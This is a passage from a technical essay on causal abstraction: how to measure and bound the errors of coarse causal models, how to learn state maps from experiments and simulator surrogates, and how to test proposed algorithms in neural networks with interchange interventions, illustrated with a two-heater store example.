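We can't tell from the theorems how common suitable systems are, but some of their conditions are much more fragile than others. Equal column sums require exact equality between physical quantities. Two heaters from the same factory might have sums of 4 and 3.98, and then the mean is no longer an exact cause. In a system that nobody designed, we should expect this equality only where something enforces it. A conservation law can do so, for instance if all the heat from either heater ends up in one of two equally large rooms. An accounting rule, such as one vote per person, can also enforce it.

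The contraction condition is an inequality, so it still holds after small changes in the coefficients. Many physical systems with friction or heat loss should satisfy it, at least near their usual state. But their surroundings always vary a little, so the equilibrium model is at best a close approximation, and only when the system settles much faster than its surroundings change. Prices and public opinion may not settle before the next disturbance, particularly if an AI system keeps acting on them.

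Leaving variables out requires no numerical coincidence, so it is the most widely applicable of the three constructions. It also simplifies the least, because the remaining equations must incorporate the ones that were removed. Most of the simplification in a useful world model will have to come from merging values, which rarely gives exact agreement outside engineered systems. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest relaxing their definition to allow approximate agreement, since a small model with slight errors may be preferable to an accurate but complicated one.

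## Measuring the error when agreement is not exact

In the unequal store, the first heater warms the building more than the second, so no equation that predicts the mean rise from the mean heating alone can be exact. An owner who only needs the mean rise to within three degrees can still use such an equation, provided the difference between the results of the two routes in the agreement condition has been measured. There are several ways to measure this difference, and the choice can affect which of two coarse models is rated better.

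### The error in the unequal store

The mean rise in the unequal store is (4·X1 + 3·X2)/2, which we can rewrite as

mean rise = 3.5 × mean heating + (X1 − X2)/4

The coarse rule "3.5 × mean heating" leaves out the last term, so its error is a quarter of the difference between the heater settings. At a mean heating of 5, the true mean rise ranges from 15 to 20 degrees, depending on how the heating is split between the heaters. The rule predicts 17.5 degrees, so it is wrong by up to 2.5 degrees.

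No other rule has a smaller worst error at this setting, because 15 and 20 are 5 degrees apart and any single prediction must miss one of them by at least 2.5 degrees. More generally, if two allowed interventions have the same translation but lead to coarse outcomes a distance D apart in the same context, every coarse model with those variables is wrong by at least D/2 for one of the two interventions.

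The error is smaller at other mean heatings. At 1 or 9, for example, the settings can differ by at most 2, so the rule is wrong by at most 0.5 degrees. If the wiring keeps the heaters within 2 units of each other, the error is at most 0.5 degrees at every mean heating. If people are equally likely to choose any split, the average error at a mean heating of 5 is 1.25 degrees. So 2.5, 0.5 and 1.25 degrees are all correct error figures for the same equation in the same store, but they are hard to interpret without the assumptions behind them.

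### Worst cases and averages

Beckers and colleagues build their measures on a distance d between coarse states, which the modeller chooses. For context u and fine intervention i, the error is the distance between the results of the two routes:

e(u, i) = d(τ(Fine(u, i)), Coarse(κ(u), ω(i)))

As before, κ assigns a coarse context to each fine one. The measures differ in how they combine these errors into one number. In the table, P(u) is the probability of context u, β is a threshold, and P(i given j) is the probability that someone who performs the coarse intervention j does so through the fine intervention i.

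| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | max over i and u of e(u, i) | How wrong can the coarse model ever be? |
| Average over contexts | max over i of Σu P(u)·e(u, i) | How wrong is it on average for the worst intervention? |
| Threshold | max over i of P(e(u, i) ≥ β) | How often can it be wrong by β or more? |
| Average over versions | max over j of Σu P(u)·Σi P(i given j)·e(u, i) | How wrong is it on average if people carry out coarse interventions in the usual ways? |

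Each measure uses the context map κ that makes the error smallest. Otherwise, someone could match sunny days in one model with rainy days in the other and blame the coarse model for the mismatch. Where there are probabilities, κ must also turn the distribution over fine contexts into the distribution over coarse ones. A person who uses the coarse model still has to know which coarse context they are in, and they can't work that out from a small error.

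The measures can favour different models. Suppose the store has a window that is open one day in ten. The store behaves like the equal store when the window is shut and like the unequal one when it is open. At a mean heating of 5, the mean rise is 20 degrees with the window shut and 20 − X2/2 with it open. We can compare a coarse model that predicts 20 with one that predicts 17.5.

| Measure at mean heating 5 | Predict 20 | Predict 17.5 |
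|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 5 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Average over contexts | 0.5 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Probability of an error of 1 degree or more | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average over versions, all splits equally likely | 0.25 degrees | about 2.4 degrees |

The cautious model has the smaller worst-case error, never more than 2.5 degrees, but it does worse on every other measure because it is wrong nearly every day. The other model would be better for planning a heating bill.

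An average also limits how often large errors happen. If the average error is 0.5 degrees, errors of 5 degrees or more can't occur on more than one day in ten. But averages over contexts apply only if whoever chooses the intervention doesn't look at the context. Suppose that the first heater is weak on one day in ten, the second is weak on a different day in ten, and a weak heater at full power warms the building by 15 degrees instead of 20. If the same heater is used every day, a prediction of 20 degrees is off by 0.5 degrees on average. A controller that picks the weak heater whenever there is one doubles the average error to 1 degree, so only the worst-case error is a limit that holds for every controller.

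Errors in opposite directions don't cancel in any of these measures. For the staff who set both heaters to 5 half of the time and otherwise use one heater alone, the rule is right on average, but its average error is 1.25 degrees, because half of the time the prediction is off by 2.5. (One caption in the paper describes the measure as the distance between average outcomes, which would be zero here, but the formula averages the distances.)

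In the deterministic case, a worst-case error of zero is equivalent to being a τ-abstraction. Beckers and colleagues claim a similar result for models with probabilities: the average error over contexts is zero exactly when the two models give the same distribution of outcomes under every allowed intervention. The windy store is a counterexample. Its coarse model gives the right distribution for either heater used alone, but on any particular day, one heater gives 20 degrees and the other gives 15. Both interventions translate to the same coarse intervention, so the coarse model predicts one temperature for both, and its two errors add up to 5 degrees. The average error is therefore at least 2.5 degrees for at least one of the heaters. This makes the measure stricter than Beckers and colleagues claim, which is useful if a controller might observe the wind.

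### Choosing the distance

The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of average. Beckers and colleagues leave it to the modeller, and give the example of a weighted distance over five variables, one of which is gender. A researcher who doesn't care about gender can give it a weight of zero, but then an error of zero no longer means that the models agree about gender. The figures above for the store measure only the error in the mean rise, in degrees.

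A more common way to compare causal models is by their graphs. The structural Hamming distance counts the pairs of variables whose arrows differ between two graphs. It is zero for the equal and unequal stores, which have the same arrows. The structural intervention distance (Peters and Bühlmann, 2015) is closer to what we need. As Beckers and colleagues restate it, it counts the pairs (X, Y) for which setting X has different effects on Y in the two models. For the two stores it is 3, because setting any of the other three variables affects the second room differently in the two models. It would also be 3 if the second heater warmed its own room by 2.99 degrees per unit instead of 2, because it counts differences without measuring their size. It also covers only interventions on single variables, so it can miss differences that appear only when two variables act together.

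### Comparing probabilities

Another family of measures compares whole distributions of outcomes. It goes back to Rischel's thesis and his 2021 paper with Weichwald, and Zennaro and colleagues call its basic measure the interventional consistency error. For a set of coarse causes and a set of coarse effects, this error is the distance between the distributions of the effects along the two routes. The overall error is the largest such distance over the pairs of causes and effects that the modeller wants to check.

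The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Jensen-Shannon distance. For distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

D(p, q) = √( ½·Σ p·log(p/m) + ½·Σ q·log(q/m) )

where each sum runs over the possible outcomes. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.83 for distributions with no outcome in common.

Zennaro and colleagues illustrate it with models from two laboratories. In Lab A's model, smoking causes tar deposits with probability 0.8, and non-smokers have none. Lung cancer has probability 0.4 with tar and 0.1 without. The probability of cancer is therefore 0.1 for someone made not to smoke and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34 for someone made to smoke. Lab B's model has only smoking and a binary health index, which is 1 with probability 0.6 for non-smokers and 0.8 for smokers. The abstraction drops tar and translates "cancer" as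 "index 1".

| Intervention | Lab A: probability of cancer | Lab B: probability of index 1 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.385 |
| Smoking | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.336 |

The paper reports the larger distance, about 0.385, as the error. This figure is hard to interpret without the probabilities. No event's probability can differ by more than √2 times the distance, which is 0.54 here, and the actual difference is 0.5.

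The distance also gives more weight to a difference in probability when one outcome is rare. In *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) compare a model in which cancer has probability 0.12 for non-smokers and 0.62 for smokers with one that gives 0.2 and 0.7. The models differ by eight percentage points for both groups, but the distance is 0.077 for non-smokers, which is the error the paper reports, and only 0.060 for smokers. This weighting may suit a modeller who worries about rare disasters.

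The Jensen-Shannon distance is a poor choice for temperatures. If one model assigns probability 1 to a mean rise of 17.5 degrees and another assigns probability 1 to 17.6, the distance takes its maximum value, just as it would for 17.5 and 40. The Wasserstein distance, which Rischel and Weichwald also suggested, avoids this problem by measuring how far one has to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.1 degrees for the first pair and 22.5 for the second.

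Zennaro and colleagues show that the errors for a few causal links aren't enough to infer the rest. A coarse model can have zero error for the effect of X on Y and of Y on Z, but not for the effect of X on Z, since X may also affect Z directly. If all pairs of causes and effects are checked, the number of comparisons grows roughly as 4^n for n coarse variables.

A coarse model can also be right about two interventions separately but wrong about them together. Suppose a timer opens and closes a store's two vents together, so that both are open half of the time and both are closed the other half. There is a draught only when exactly one vent is open. If someone holds either vent open or closed, the timer still controls the other, so there is a draught half of the time. A coarse model that always gives a draught a probability of one half is then correct. If someone holds both vents open, there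 is never a draught, but the model still gives it a probability of one half.

### Information lost

Since a coarse model with a single state has zero consistency error, Zennaro and colleagues add a penalty in their 2022 paper. They look for the abstraction with the smallest value of

consistency error + λ × information loss

where λ sets the relative importance of the two. To measure the loss, they take the coarse model's distribution and spread the probability of each coarse state evenly over the fine states that it could stand for. The loss is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the result and the fine model's own distribution. For a coarse model that drops one variable from the smoking model and has zero consistency error, the loss is about 0.44.

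That penalty uses only distributions without interventions. Their 2023 paper applies the same idea to interventions, which yields three more measures alongside the consistency error. All four compare two ways of getting from a starting model to an ending model, and they differ in whether the start and the end are the fine or the coarse model.

| Measure | Start and end | One way | Other way |
|---|---|---|---|
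| Consistency error | fine intervention, coarse outcome | run fine model, summarise | summarise, run coarse model |
| Information loss | fine intervention, fine outcome | run fine model | summarise, run coarse model, spread evenly |
| Superresolution information loss | coarse intervention, coarse outcome | run coarse model | spread evenly, run fine model, summarise |
| Superresolution consistency | coarse intervention, fine outcome | spread evenly, run fine model | run coarse model, spread evenly |

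Information loss is always the largest of the four errors, and superresolution information loss is the smallest. Which one matters depends on how the answer is used. A doctor who only wants the health index needs a low consistency error, but the laboratory needs low information loss if it feeds the answer back into its detailed model. In a simulation of the laboratory's case, the fine model gave smokers a 77% probability of a car accident. Replacing part of it with the coarse model that had the lowest information loss changed this to 68%, while using the one with the lowest consistency error changed it to 34%.

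Two of the measures start by spreading a coarse intervention evenly over its fine versions. The paper acknowledges that this may be physically meaningless. In the unequal store, it means assuming that a mean heating of 5 is as likely to come from one heater alone as from both at 5. This assumption needs the same evidence as any other intervention distribution.

Measuring information loss also does not always expose an empty model. Lab B's state map merges no values of smoking or cancer, so its information loss equals its consistency error, 0.385. A model that gives cancer and no cancer equal probability, whatever the person does, has a largest distance from Lab A's probabilities of about 0.32, so it still scores better than Lab B's model. This ranking is fair to Lab B's probabilities, but it means that a modeller should look at what the coarse model predicts as well as at its score.

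### When the distribution over contexts shifts

The averages over contexts depend on P(u), which someone usually has to estimate from past data. In the store with the window, predicting 20 degrees has an average error of 0.5 degrees when the window is open on 10% of days. If a hot summer raises this to 20% of days, the average error rises to 1 degree. If someone leaves the window open all year, the average error is 5 degrees, the same as the worst case.

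Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, guard against such shifts by requiring a coarse model to work for a whole set of distributions over contexts. This lies between an exact transformation, which considers one distribution, and a uniform transformation, which considers all of them. The set contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance ε of the observed one, in a version that averages squared distances and takes the square root at the end. They then look for the state map with the smallest error under the worst distribution in the set:

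min over τ, max over distributions within ε, of the average error over interventions

A larger ε protects against larger shifts but makes the model more conservative, like the model that predicted 17.5 degrees.

One can calculate a value of ε large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability. With more than two variables, this value shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n), where N is the number of samples and n is the number of variables in the larger model. With ten variables, halving ε therefore takes about a thousand times as much data. The guarantee assumes that extreme values are very rare and that the data come from the situation in which people will use the model. If the climate changes after the data are collected, the modeller has to choose ε by judgment.

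A second theorem limits the error after a shift. If z is the typical error on the observed data for some intervention (the root mean square), the typical error after the shift is at most

z + ‖T‖·ε_fine + ε_coarse

where ε_fine and ε_coarse are the sizes of the shifts in the two models, and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which the state map, a table of coefficients T, can stretch a difference between fine states. For a map that averages two heaters and two rooms, this factor is about 0.71, so averaging reduces the effect of a shift.

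However, the formula adds the shift to each variable directly and keeps the contribution of that variable's causes fixed, so it omits changes passed on from those causes. In the equal store, a timer that sets both heaters one unit higher also warms both rooms by four degrees. A bound for the store would have to include the shift after it has passed through the equations.

The framework has other limits, some of which Felekis and colleagues acknowledge. The state map must be linear, and the modeller must already know the intervention map and either know the causal graph or have a good estimate of it. The outside factors must also be independent of each other, which excludes a timer that always gives both heaters the same setting. For safety, the main difficulty is that they average over interventions, because an average is easier to compute. According to their survey, early work took the maximum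 over interventions, and several later papers switched to averages. A state map may have a small error for a typical action even in the worst weather, but a large error for one particular action, and an AI system might tend to choose that action. A verifier would have to take the maximum over both weather and actions.

### How errors add up in a chain of models

Modellers often simplify in stages. To get from molecules to the ideal gas law, one can first pretend that the molecules collide without friction, which is an approximation, and then replace their kinetic energies with a temperature, which is an abstraction. The resulting error depends on the order of the stages.

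If an exact abstraction is then approximated, the only error is the one the approximation introduces. For example, the rule "4 × mean heating" is exact for the equal store. Replacing 4 with 3.9 changes the prediction by at most 1 degree, because the mean heating is at most 10, so the new rule is within 1 degree of the equal store.

If the approximation comes first, Beckers and colleagues prove that the final error is at most k·α. Here α is the worst error of the approximate fine model, and k is the largest ratio between a difference in coarse outcomes and the difference in fine outcomes that produced it:

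k = max over u and i of d_coarse(τ(v′), τ(v)) / d_fine(v′, v)

where v′ is the true fine outcome and v is the approximate one.

Suppose an engineer ignores the draughty window and describes the unequal store as if it were the equal store. This description is right about the first room but overstates the rise in the second by X2, which can be up to 10 degrees. If we measure the error by the worse of the two rooms, α is 10. Averaging the rooms halves the error, so k is 1/2, and the rule "4 × mean heating" is wrong by up to 5 degrees. Fitting the coarse rule directly to the real store gives "3.5 × mean heating", whose maximum error is half as large.

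Other state maps increase errors. Suppose the coarse variable is 1 if the mean rise exceeds the limit of 20 degrees and 0 otherwise. If the true rise is 20.1 and the approximate model gives 19.9, a difference of 0.2 degrees becomes a difference of 1, so k is at least 5. Values closer together on opposite sides of the limit make k larger still. A coarse variable that records only whether the limit was breached can therefore give the wrong answer because of a tiny error in the fine model.

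When both stages are approximate, the same reasoning shows that the total error is at most L·α1 + α2. Here α1 and α2 are the errors of the first and second stages, and L is the largest factor by which the second state map can stretch a difference. In the unequal store, the first stage can be off by up to 2.5 degrees Celsius. Converting to Fahrenheit multiplies this by 1.8, which gives 4.5, and rounding predictions to whole degrees adds at most 0.5, so the final figure is within 5 degrees Fahrenheit of the truth.

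For the Jensen-Shannon distance, the factor L is never more than 1, because summarising two distributions in the same way can't move them further apart. The total error of a chain is therefore at most the sum of the errors of its stages, which is the reason Rischel gave for choosing this distance. The total can be smaller than the error of the first stage, since a later model may happen to correct an earlier error.

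### When an approximate abstraction doesn't split

Beckers and colleagues show that an approximate abstraction can't always be expressed as an exact abstraction combined with an approximation. When it can, one can find the source of the error, in either the fine or the coarse model, and correct it there.

Their first example has three variables, A, B and C, which can be 0 or 1 and are all 0 unless someone intervenes. The coarse model records whether A differs from B and whether B differs from C, and always predicts that neither pair differs. The allowed interventions set A alone or B alone. Neither fixes the value of a coarse variable, so both correspond to no intervention on the coarse model. If someone sets B to 1, it differs from both A and C, so the coarse model is wrong about both comparisons. Measured by straight-line distance, the error is √2.

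The coarse model would be exact only if A, B and C had different equations that kept all three equal under every allowed intervention. A would then have to follow B when someone sets B, and B would have to follow A when someone sets A, which is a causal loop that the theory excludes. Allowing loops wouldn't help, because "all 0" and "all 1" would both solve the equations when nobody intervenes.

In the second example, no coarse model without loops is exact. X2 copies X1, and X3 copies X2. The coarse model puts X1 and X3 in one variable and X2 in another. Setting X1 and X3 changes X2, and setting X2 changes X3, so each coarse variable has to affect the other. A model with loops can be exact here if the first coarse variable takes its X3 part from the second, and the second copies the X1 part of the first. This model has a unique solution and gets every allowed intervention right. Rubenstein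 and colleagues' definition would permit it.

Checking a proposed split is quick, but finding one may take a long search. There is an efficient method when each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of fine variables. Beckers and colleagues prove that, in this case, new equations for the fine variables that make the given coarse model exact can be constructed in time polynomial in the number of contexts times the number of interventions. The method chooses one representative fine state for each coarse value. Whenever the coarse equations give a group some value, the new fine equations put the group in the representative state for that value.

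The theorem needs a condition that the paper doesn't state. Suppose one group contains A and B, the coarse variable records whether they differ, and in the coarse model they never do. If people can set A or B alone, A must again follow B and B must follow A. The construction works if every allowed intervention sets whole groups, as when people in the store always set both heaters.

Even then, the new fine model may be nothing like the real system, since the theorem requires only that it have the same variables, contexts and interventions. For the rule "3.5 × mean heating", we could choose representative states in which both rooms have the same temperature. The new equations are then

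Y1 = Y2 = 1.75·X1 + 1.75·X2

The coarse rule is exact for this imaginary store. But with the first heater at 10 and the second off, the first room warms by 17.5 degrees in the imaginary store and by 30 in the real one. The fine model is therefore wrong by 12.5 degrees, although the coarse rule is never wrong by more than 2.5.

A better choice exists in this case:

- Y1 = 2.75·X1 + 1.25·X2
- Y2 = 0.75·X1 + 2.25·X2

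Each heater now contributes a total of 3.5 degrees per unit, so the rule is exact, and neither room's temperature is ever off by more than 2.5 degrees. These equations don't come from the theorem. A modeller who wants to attribute the coarse model's error to a small mistake in the fine one has to search for the closest suitable fine model, and may find that none is close.

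## Testing the coarse model against simulators, experiments and neural networks

We could calculate the coarse model's error in the store example because we had the store's equations. Nobody has such equations for a factory or a real epidemic. A neural network's equations are known, but there are too many to simplify by hand. Researchers therefore fit a coarse model, a state map or an intervention map to data and test the result under interventions. How much they can test depends on their access to the fine model. Some have only records of what the system did, or the results of a few experiments. Others have a simulator that can run any intervention, or a network in which they can read and set every internal value.

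### Undisturbed data and a causal diagram

In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) consider a modeller who only has records of the system without interventions. Their example is a hypothetical cancer drug given in two doses, a month apart. Half of the patients are wealthy, and wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses. They also have better food and medical care, without which the drug doesn't work. A wealthy patient who takes both doses recovers with probability 0.9, and every other patient recovers with probability 0.1.

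The coarse model drops wealth and records only whether a patient took both doses. About 94% of the patients who did are wealthy, so their recovery rate in the records is

0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1 ≈ 0.85

A coarse model with a recovery rate of 0.85 for treated patients and 0.1 for untreated ones fits the records exactly. But if doctors gave both doses to everyone, only half of the treated patients would be wealthy, and their recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

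Xia and Bareinboim prove that the Causal Hierarchy Theorem also applies between a fine model and a coarse one, so the modeller has to add causal knowledge to the data. They propose adding this knowledge as a cluster diagram. A separate neural network represents the equation for each coarse variable, and its inputs are random noise and the variable's direct causes in the diagram. Variables joined by a two-headed arrow share noise.

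Once the diagram is fixed, the data determine the effect of an intervention if every coarse model with this diagram that fits the data predicts the same effect. In the drug example, dropping wealth puts a two-headed arrow between treatment and recovery. Models that predict 0.85 and models that predict 0.5 then both fit the data, so the data don't determine the effect. If the coarse model keeps wealth as a variable, the same data give 0.5.

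*The Causal-Neural Connection* offers a practical check on whether the data determine an effect. The modeller trains two models that fit the data, one making the effect as large as possible and the other as small as possible. If their estimates differ, the data don't determine the effect. The check depends on a correct diagram, though, and if the modeller forgot the two-headed arrow, both models would give 0.85.

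### Experiments at both levels

Sometimes researchers have experiments on both the fine and the coarse system but no equations for either. Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, learn a state map from such data. They assume that the modeller knows both causal graphs, the list of interventions and how each one translates. Their method, COTA, has three steps:

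1. For each fine intervention and its translation, collect samples of the outcomes at both levels.
2. Find a transport plan for each pair. This is a table of how much of each fine state's probability goes to each coarse state, chosen to make the total cost of the moves small.
3. Average the plans, and read off a distribution over coarse states for each fine state.

The result depends on the penalty for sending a fine state to a coarse one. COTA reduces this penalty for every intervention on the list that fits both states. For example, if "make the person smoke" has the same meaning at both levels, it reduces the penalty for sending a smoker to a smoker, but not for sending a smoker to a non-smoker. COTA also links the plans through the causal graphs, because the graphs determine how an intervention changes the probabilities.

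Felekis and colleagues leave out one pair of interventions, learn the map from the others, and measure its error on that pair. They do this 50 times. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon error for a fine model in which smoking causes tar deposits and tar causes cancer, and a coarse model that omits the tar. The conventional cost just counts differences between the states.

| Method | Cost based on interventions | Conventional cost |
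|---|---|---|
| COTA | 0.010 | 0.087 |
| Separate plans, then averaged | 0.013 | 0.093 |
| Separate maps, then averaged | 0.023 | 0.169 |
| One plan between average distributions | 0.233 | 0.323 |

COTA has the smallest error, but nearly all of its advantage comes from the cost function. Linking the transport plans reduces the error only from 0.013 to 0.010, which is within the reported uncertainty. On a larger simulation of lung cancer, the best version of COTA has an error of 0.263 and the best baseline 0.294. Some of that margin may come from tuning, because the researchers tried 100 combinations of COTA's weights and the baselines have no weights to tune.

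The list of interventions also limits how informative the cost is. When the only interventions set tar to 0 or 1, the conventional cost did better (0.229 against 0.249). It also did better on experimental data from battery manufacturing (0.220 against 0.379), which again included few interventions.

The battery data come from two laboratories that coat electrodes. Both varied a machine setting called the comma gap and measured how much material ended up on the electrode. One laboratory measured this at several positions and the other at a single position. The learned map converts the first laboratory's measurements into the second's format. The researchers then removed the results for one comma gap from the second laboratory's data and predicted them. The figures are mean squared errors.

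| Data used for the prediction | Error with COTA |
|---|---|
| Second laboratory only | 1.40 ± 1.39 |
| Second laboratory, plus everything from the first | 0.19 ± 0.04 |
| Both laboratories, with the comma gap missing from both | 0.80 ± 0.55 |

The prediction is good when the first laboratory has tried the missing setting, and much worse when nobody has. The test in the second case also includes the first laboratory's results at that setting, so the comparison isn't perfect. An abstraction is useful for carrying the result of an experiment from one level to another, but someone still has to run the experiment.

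COTA's errors are lower than those of an earlier method by Zennaro and colleagues, which were 1.86, 0.22 and 1.22. But the two methods' errors already differ in the first row, where neither uses converted data, so something other than the learned map must account for some of the difference.

### The same interventions under noisier conditions

Felekis and colleagues tested their 2026 method, which protects a state map against shifts in the outside factors, in a different way. They fitted maps to clean data and tested them on data with added random noise, keeping the interventions the same. One task used the battery data. Another used coloured pictures of digits, where the map had to turn 32 × 32 colour pixels into 64 numbers from a separate, already trained network. The table gives the average squared errors with the full amount of noise.

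| Method | Batteries | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on undisturbed data, better of two versions | 3,035 | 471 |
| Fit to average distributions | 357 | 15,349 |
| Fit to all interventions, no protection | 320 | 22,201 |
| Protected, amount set by the theorem | 297 | 215 |
| Protected, best amount | 268 | 48 |

For the batteries, the protected method's advantage is small compared with the spread, since the errors of 320 and 268 each have a standard deviation of more than 140. For the digits, the advantage is very large, probably because the method penalises large coefficients. A map with thousands of inputs can use very large coefficients to fit clean data, but they also magnify noise. An ordinary penalty on large coefficients might achieve much of the same improvement, but the comparison doesn't include one. The figures in the last row also slightly overstate the method's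 performance, because they use whichever amount of protection did best.

Protection can reduce accuracy when conditions don't change. In simulations with linear equations and little noise, the unprotected map was slightly more accurate. In a nonlinear simulation, the protected map was better even without added noise.

The researchers added noise to each measured variable separately. This imitates faulty sensors well, but a cold winter would change the causes first and then everything that depends on them. The test also includes no new interventions, so a good score is little evidence of how well the map would work under one.

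### Surrogates for simulators

A modeller can try any intervention that a simulator allows, given enough time to run it. Agent-based models, which simulate each person or animal separately, can be slow, so people replace them with simpler surrogates. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) treats the surrogate as the coarse model and the simulator as the fine one.

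Their main example is an epidemic on a grid, where each cell is a person who is susceptible, infected or recovered. At each step, a susceptible person with k infected neighbours catches the disease with probability

1 − (1 − α)^k

where α is the chance of catching it from one neighbour. Infected people recover with some probability, and recovered people lose their immunity with another. A lockdown sets α to zero for five steps, starting between steps 5 and 10. The state map counts the people in each condition, so the surrogate has no information about who lives next to whom.

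Dyer and colleagues fix the state map in advance, then train the surrogate together with a small network that translates the simulator's three probabilities into the surrogate's rates. The translation is needed because the chance of infection per neighbour on a grid means something different from an infection rate in a population where everybody mixes.

They tried three surrogates: the standard differential equation for such an epidemic, a neural network, and a combination that feeds the equation's output into a network. They trained each surrogate on two sets of 1,000 simulator runs. The runs in the first set varied in their probabilities and in the number of people infected at the start, but had no lockdowns. The second set also included lockdowns. The table gives the median squared errors over five repeats, in the paper's units.

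| Surrogate | Test includes lockdowns: trained with them | Trained without | Test has no lockdowns: trained with them | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 3.48 | 49.4 | 4.13 | 2.95 |
| Equation and network | 3.35 | 18.5 | 3.59 | 2.52 |
| Equation | 8.15 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 4.36 |

The network trained without lockdowns ranks second in accuracy when there are no lockdowns but last when there are, with an error 14 times that of the same network trained with lockdowns.

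Such errors could lead to bad decisions. In the simulator, every lockdown reduces infections. The network trained without lockdowns never ranked "no lockdown" worst, and ranked it best in one of five repeats. In one example, the combined surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. None of the surrogates trained with lockdowns ranked "no lockdown" best, although the equation failed to rank it worst in two of five repeats. Dyer and colleagues suggest using the ranking of options as a benchmark, which seems right for a model meant to help somebody choose.

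The paper calls the runs without lockdowns observational, but the experimenters intervened in each of them by setting the infection probabilities and the initial number of cases. The experiment therefore shows that a surrogate can learn the effects of a thousand interventions of one kind and still be badly wrong about another kind.

Among the surrogates trained without lockdowns, the two that contain the epidemic equation had less than half the plain network's error in the lockdown test. Their errors were still large, perhaps because the learned translation had compensated for flaws in the equation in ways that stopped working once transmission fell to zero.

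Training on more kinds of intervention also makes the surrogates less accurate on runs without lockdowns. Dyer and colleagues describe the loss as minor, which is fair for the two surrogates that contain a network, but the equation's error rises from 4.36 to 18.4. Only the translation of the rates can be adjusted in the equation, so fitting it to runs both with and without lockdowns requires a compromise.

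A second example simulates grass, sheep and wolves, with bears introduced at some point. Including the bears in the training data halved the network's error in the numbers of animals (from 330 to 165) and reduced the combined surrogate's from 223 to 179. The error of the surrogate based only on standard population equations fell from about 20,200 to 4,200, but this was still 25 times the network's, because the right training data can't make up for a coarse model's equations being too simple.

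The test interventions in the epidemic example came from the same distribution as those in the second training set. The test therefore covers new combinations of probabilities, initial cases and starting times, but no partial lockdowns, no second lockdowns and none that start at step 30. Dyer and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that the surrogate is badly wrong about an intervention drawn from the training distribution:

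P(error ≥ ε) ≤ average cross-entropy / ε

The cross-entropy measures how improbable the simulator's results are under the surrogate, and it can be estimated from runs. But it includes the simulator's randomness, so it stays above zero even for a perfect surrogate. For the best surrogate in the lockdown test it was about 1,990, so the bound shows only that at most a tenth of interventions have errors above 19,900.

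The bound also doesn't apply to an intervention that someone chose because it looked best in the surrogate. Out of many options, the one with the best predicted result is often one where the surrogate's prediction is too favorable. The remedy is to run the chosen option in the simulator before acting on it, which is practical here because the surrogates were only about three times as fast.

### Copying values between runs of a neural network

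In a neural network, the fine variables are the numbers that its neurons calculate, and a researcher can read or replace any of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a network uses. A proposed algorithm with named intermediate steps is a coarse model of the network, and the standard way to test it is an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run into another.

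Suppose that a network receives the settings of the equal store's two heaters and the temperature before heating, and correctly outputs the mean temperature afterwards. A researcher suspects that it first calculates the mean heating, stores this in a particular neuron, and then calculates 4 × mean heating + starting temperature. The test goes like this:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as heaters at 2 and 4 and a starting temperature of 10 degrees. The mean heating is 3, and the output is 22.
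2. Run it on a source input, such as heaters at 8 and 6 and a starting temperature of 5 degrees. The mean heating is 7, and the output is 33.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace the value of the suspected neuron with its value from the source run.
4. Do the same in the coarse model. With a mean heating of 7 and a starting temperature of 10, it gives 4 × 7 + 10 = 38.
5. Compare the network's new output with 38.

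A wrong answer can show what the neuron does. If the output is still 22, the neuron had no effect. If it is 33, the neuron also carried the starting temperature. Ordinary testing can't distinguish these cases because the network answers correctly in all of them.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs of inputs for which the network's output matches the coarse model's prediction. Because it is an average over pairs, it can be high even if the predictions always fail on a rare type of input. It can also be high when the neuron being tested has no effect on the output. Suppose the network only outputs whether the temperature exceeds 30 degrees, and copying the mean heating should change the answer for 10% of pairs. A neuron with no effect then scores 90%, because the answer should stay the same for the other pairs. It is better to report accuracy separately for the pairs where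 the answer should change.

Often no single neuron holds the value of a coarse variable. Suppose three neurons in our network hold the two heater settings and the starting temperature, and the output neuron adds them up with the right weights. Copying the first neuron gives heaters of 8 and 4 and an output of 34, but the coarse model predicts 38 when the mean heating is set to 7. The researcher can instead recode the two heater neurons as their mean and their difference, which are 3 and −2 in the base run. Replacing the mean with 7 and keeping the difference gives heaters of 6 and 8 and the predicted output of 38.

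Distributed alignment search looks for such recodings automatically. It rotates the space of a layer's values, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between paired inputs, and adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the coarse model's predictions as often as possible. The network itself stays fixed. Because the rotation is a fitted state map, the researcher has to test it on pairs of inputs that weren't used to fit it.

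In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) bring these techniques into one framework. They extend the theory from interventions that replace an equation to ones that transform it in any way, which covers changing part of a recoded layer. They describe many of the field's methods as ways of finding or testing abstractions, including activation patching (copying values between runs), the search for circuits, and steering a network by adding to its internal values. They also allow for degrees of faithfulness, since few real networks match a simple algorithm exactly.

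An interchange test has limits even though the researcher can see the whole network. It copies values from real runs, so it never tries values outside the range of those runs. It can also combine a copied value with others that never occur with it in practice, and the network may then respond in a way it never does in normal use.

### When the state map does the work

The recoding in the last example deserves suspicion. The three neurons only held the inputs, and nothing in the network had calculated the mean heating until the recoding did. We can make the same layer fit a different algorithm, which first calculates the difference D between the heaters and then

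output = 4 × second heater + 2·D + starting temperature

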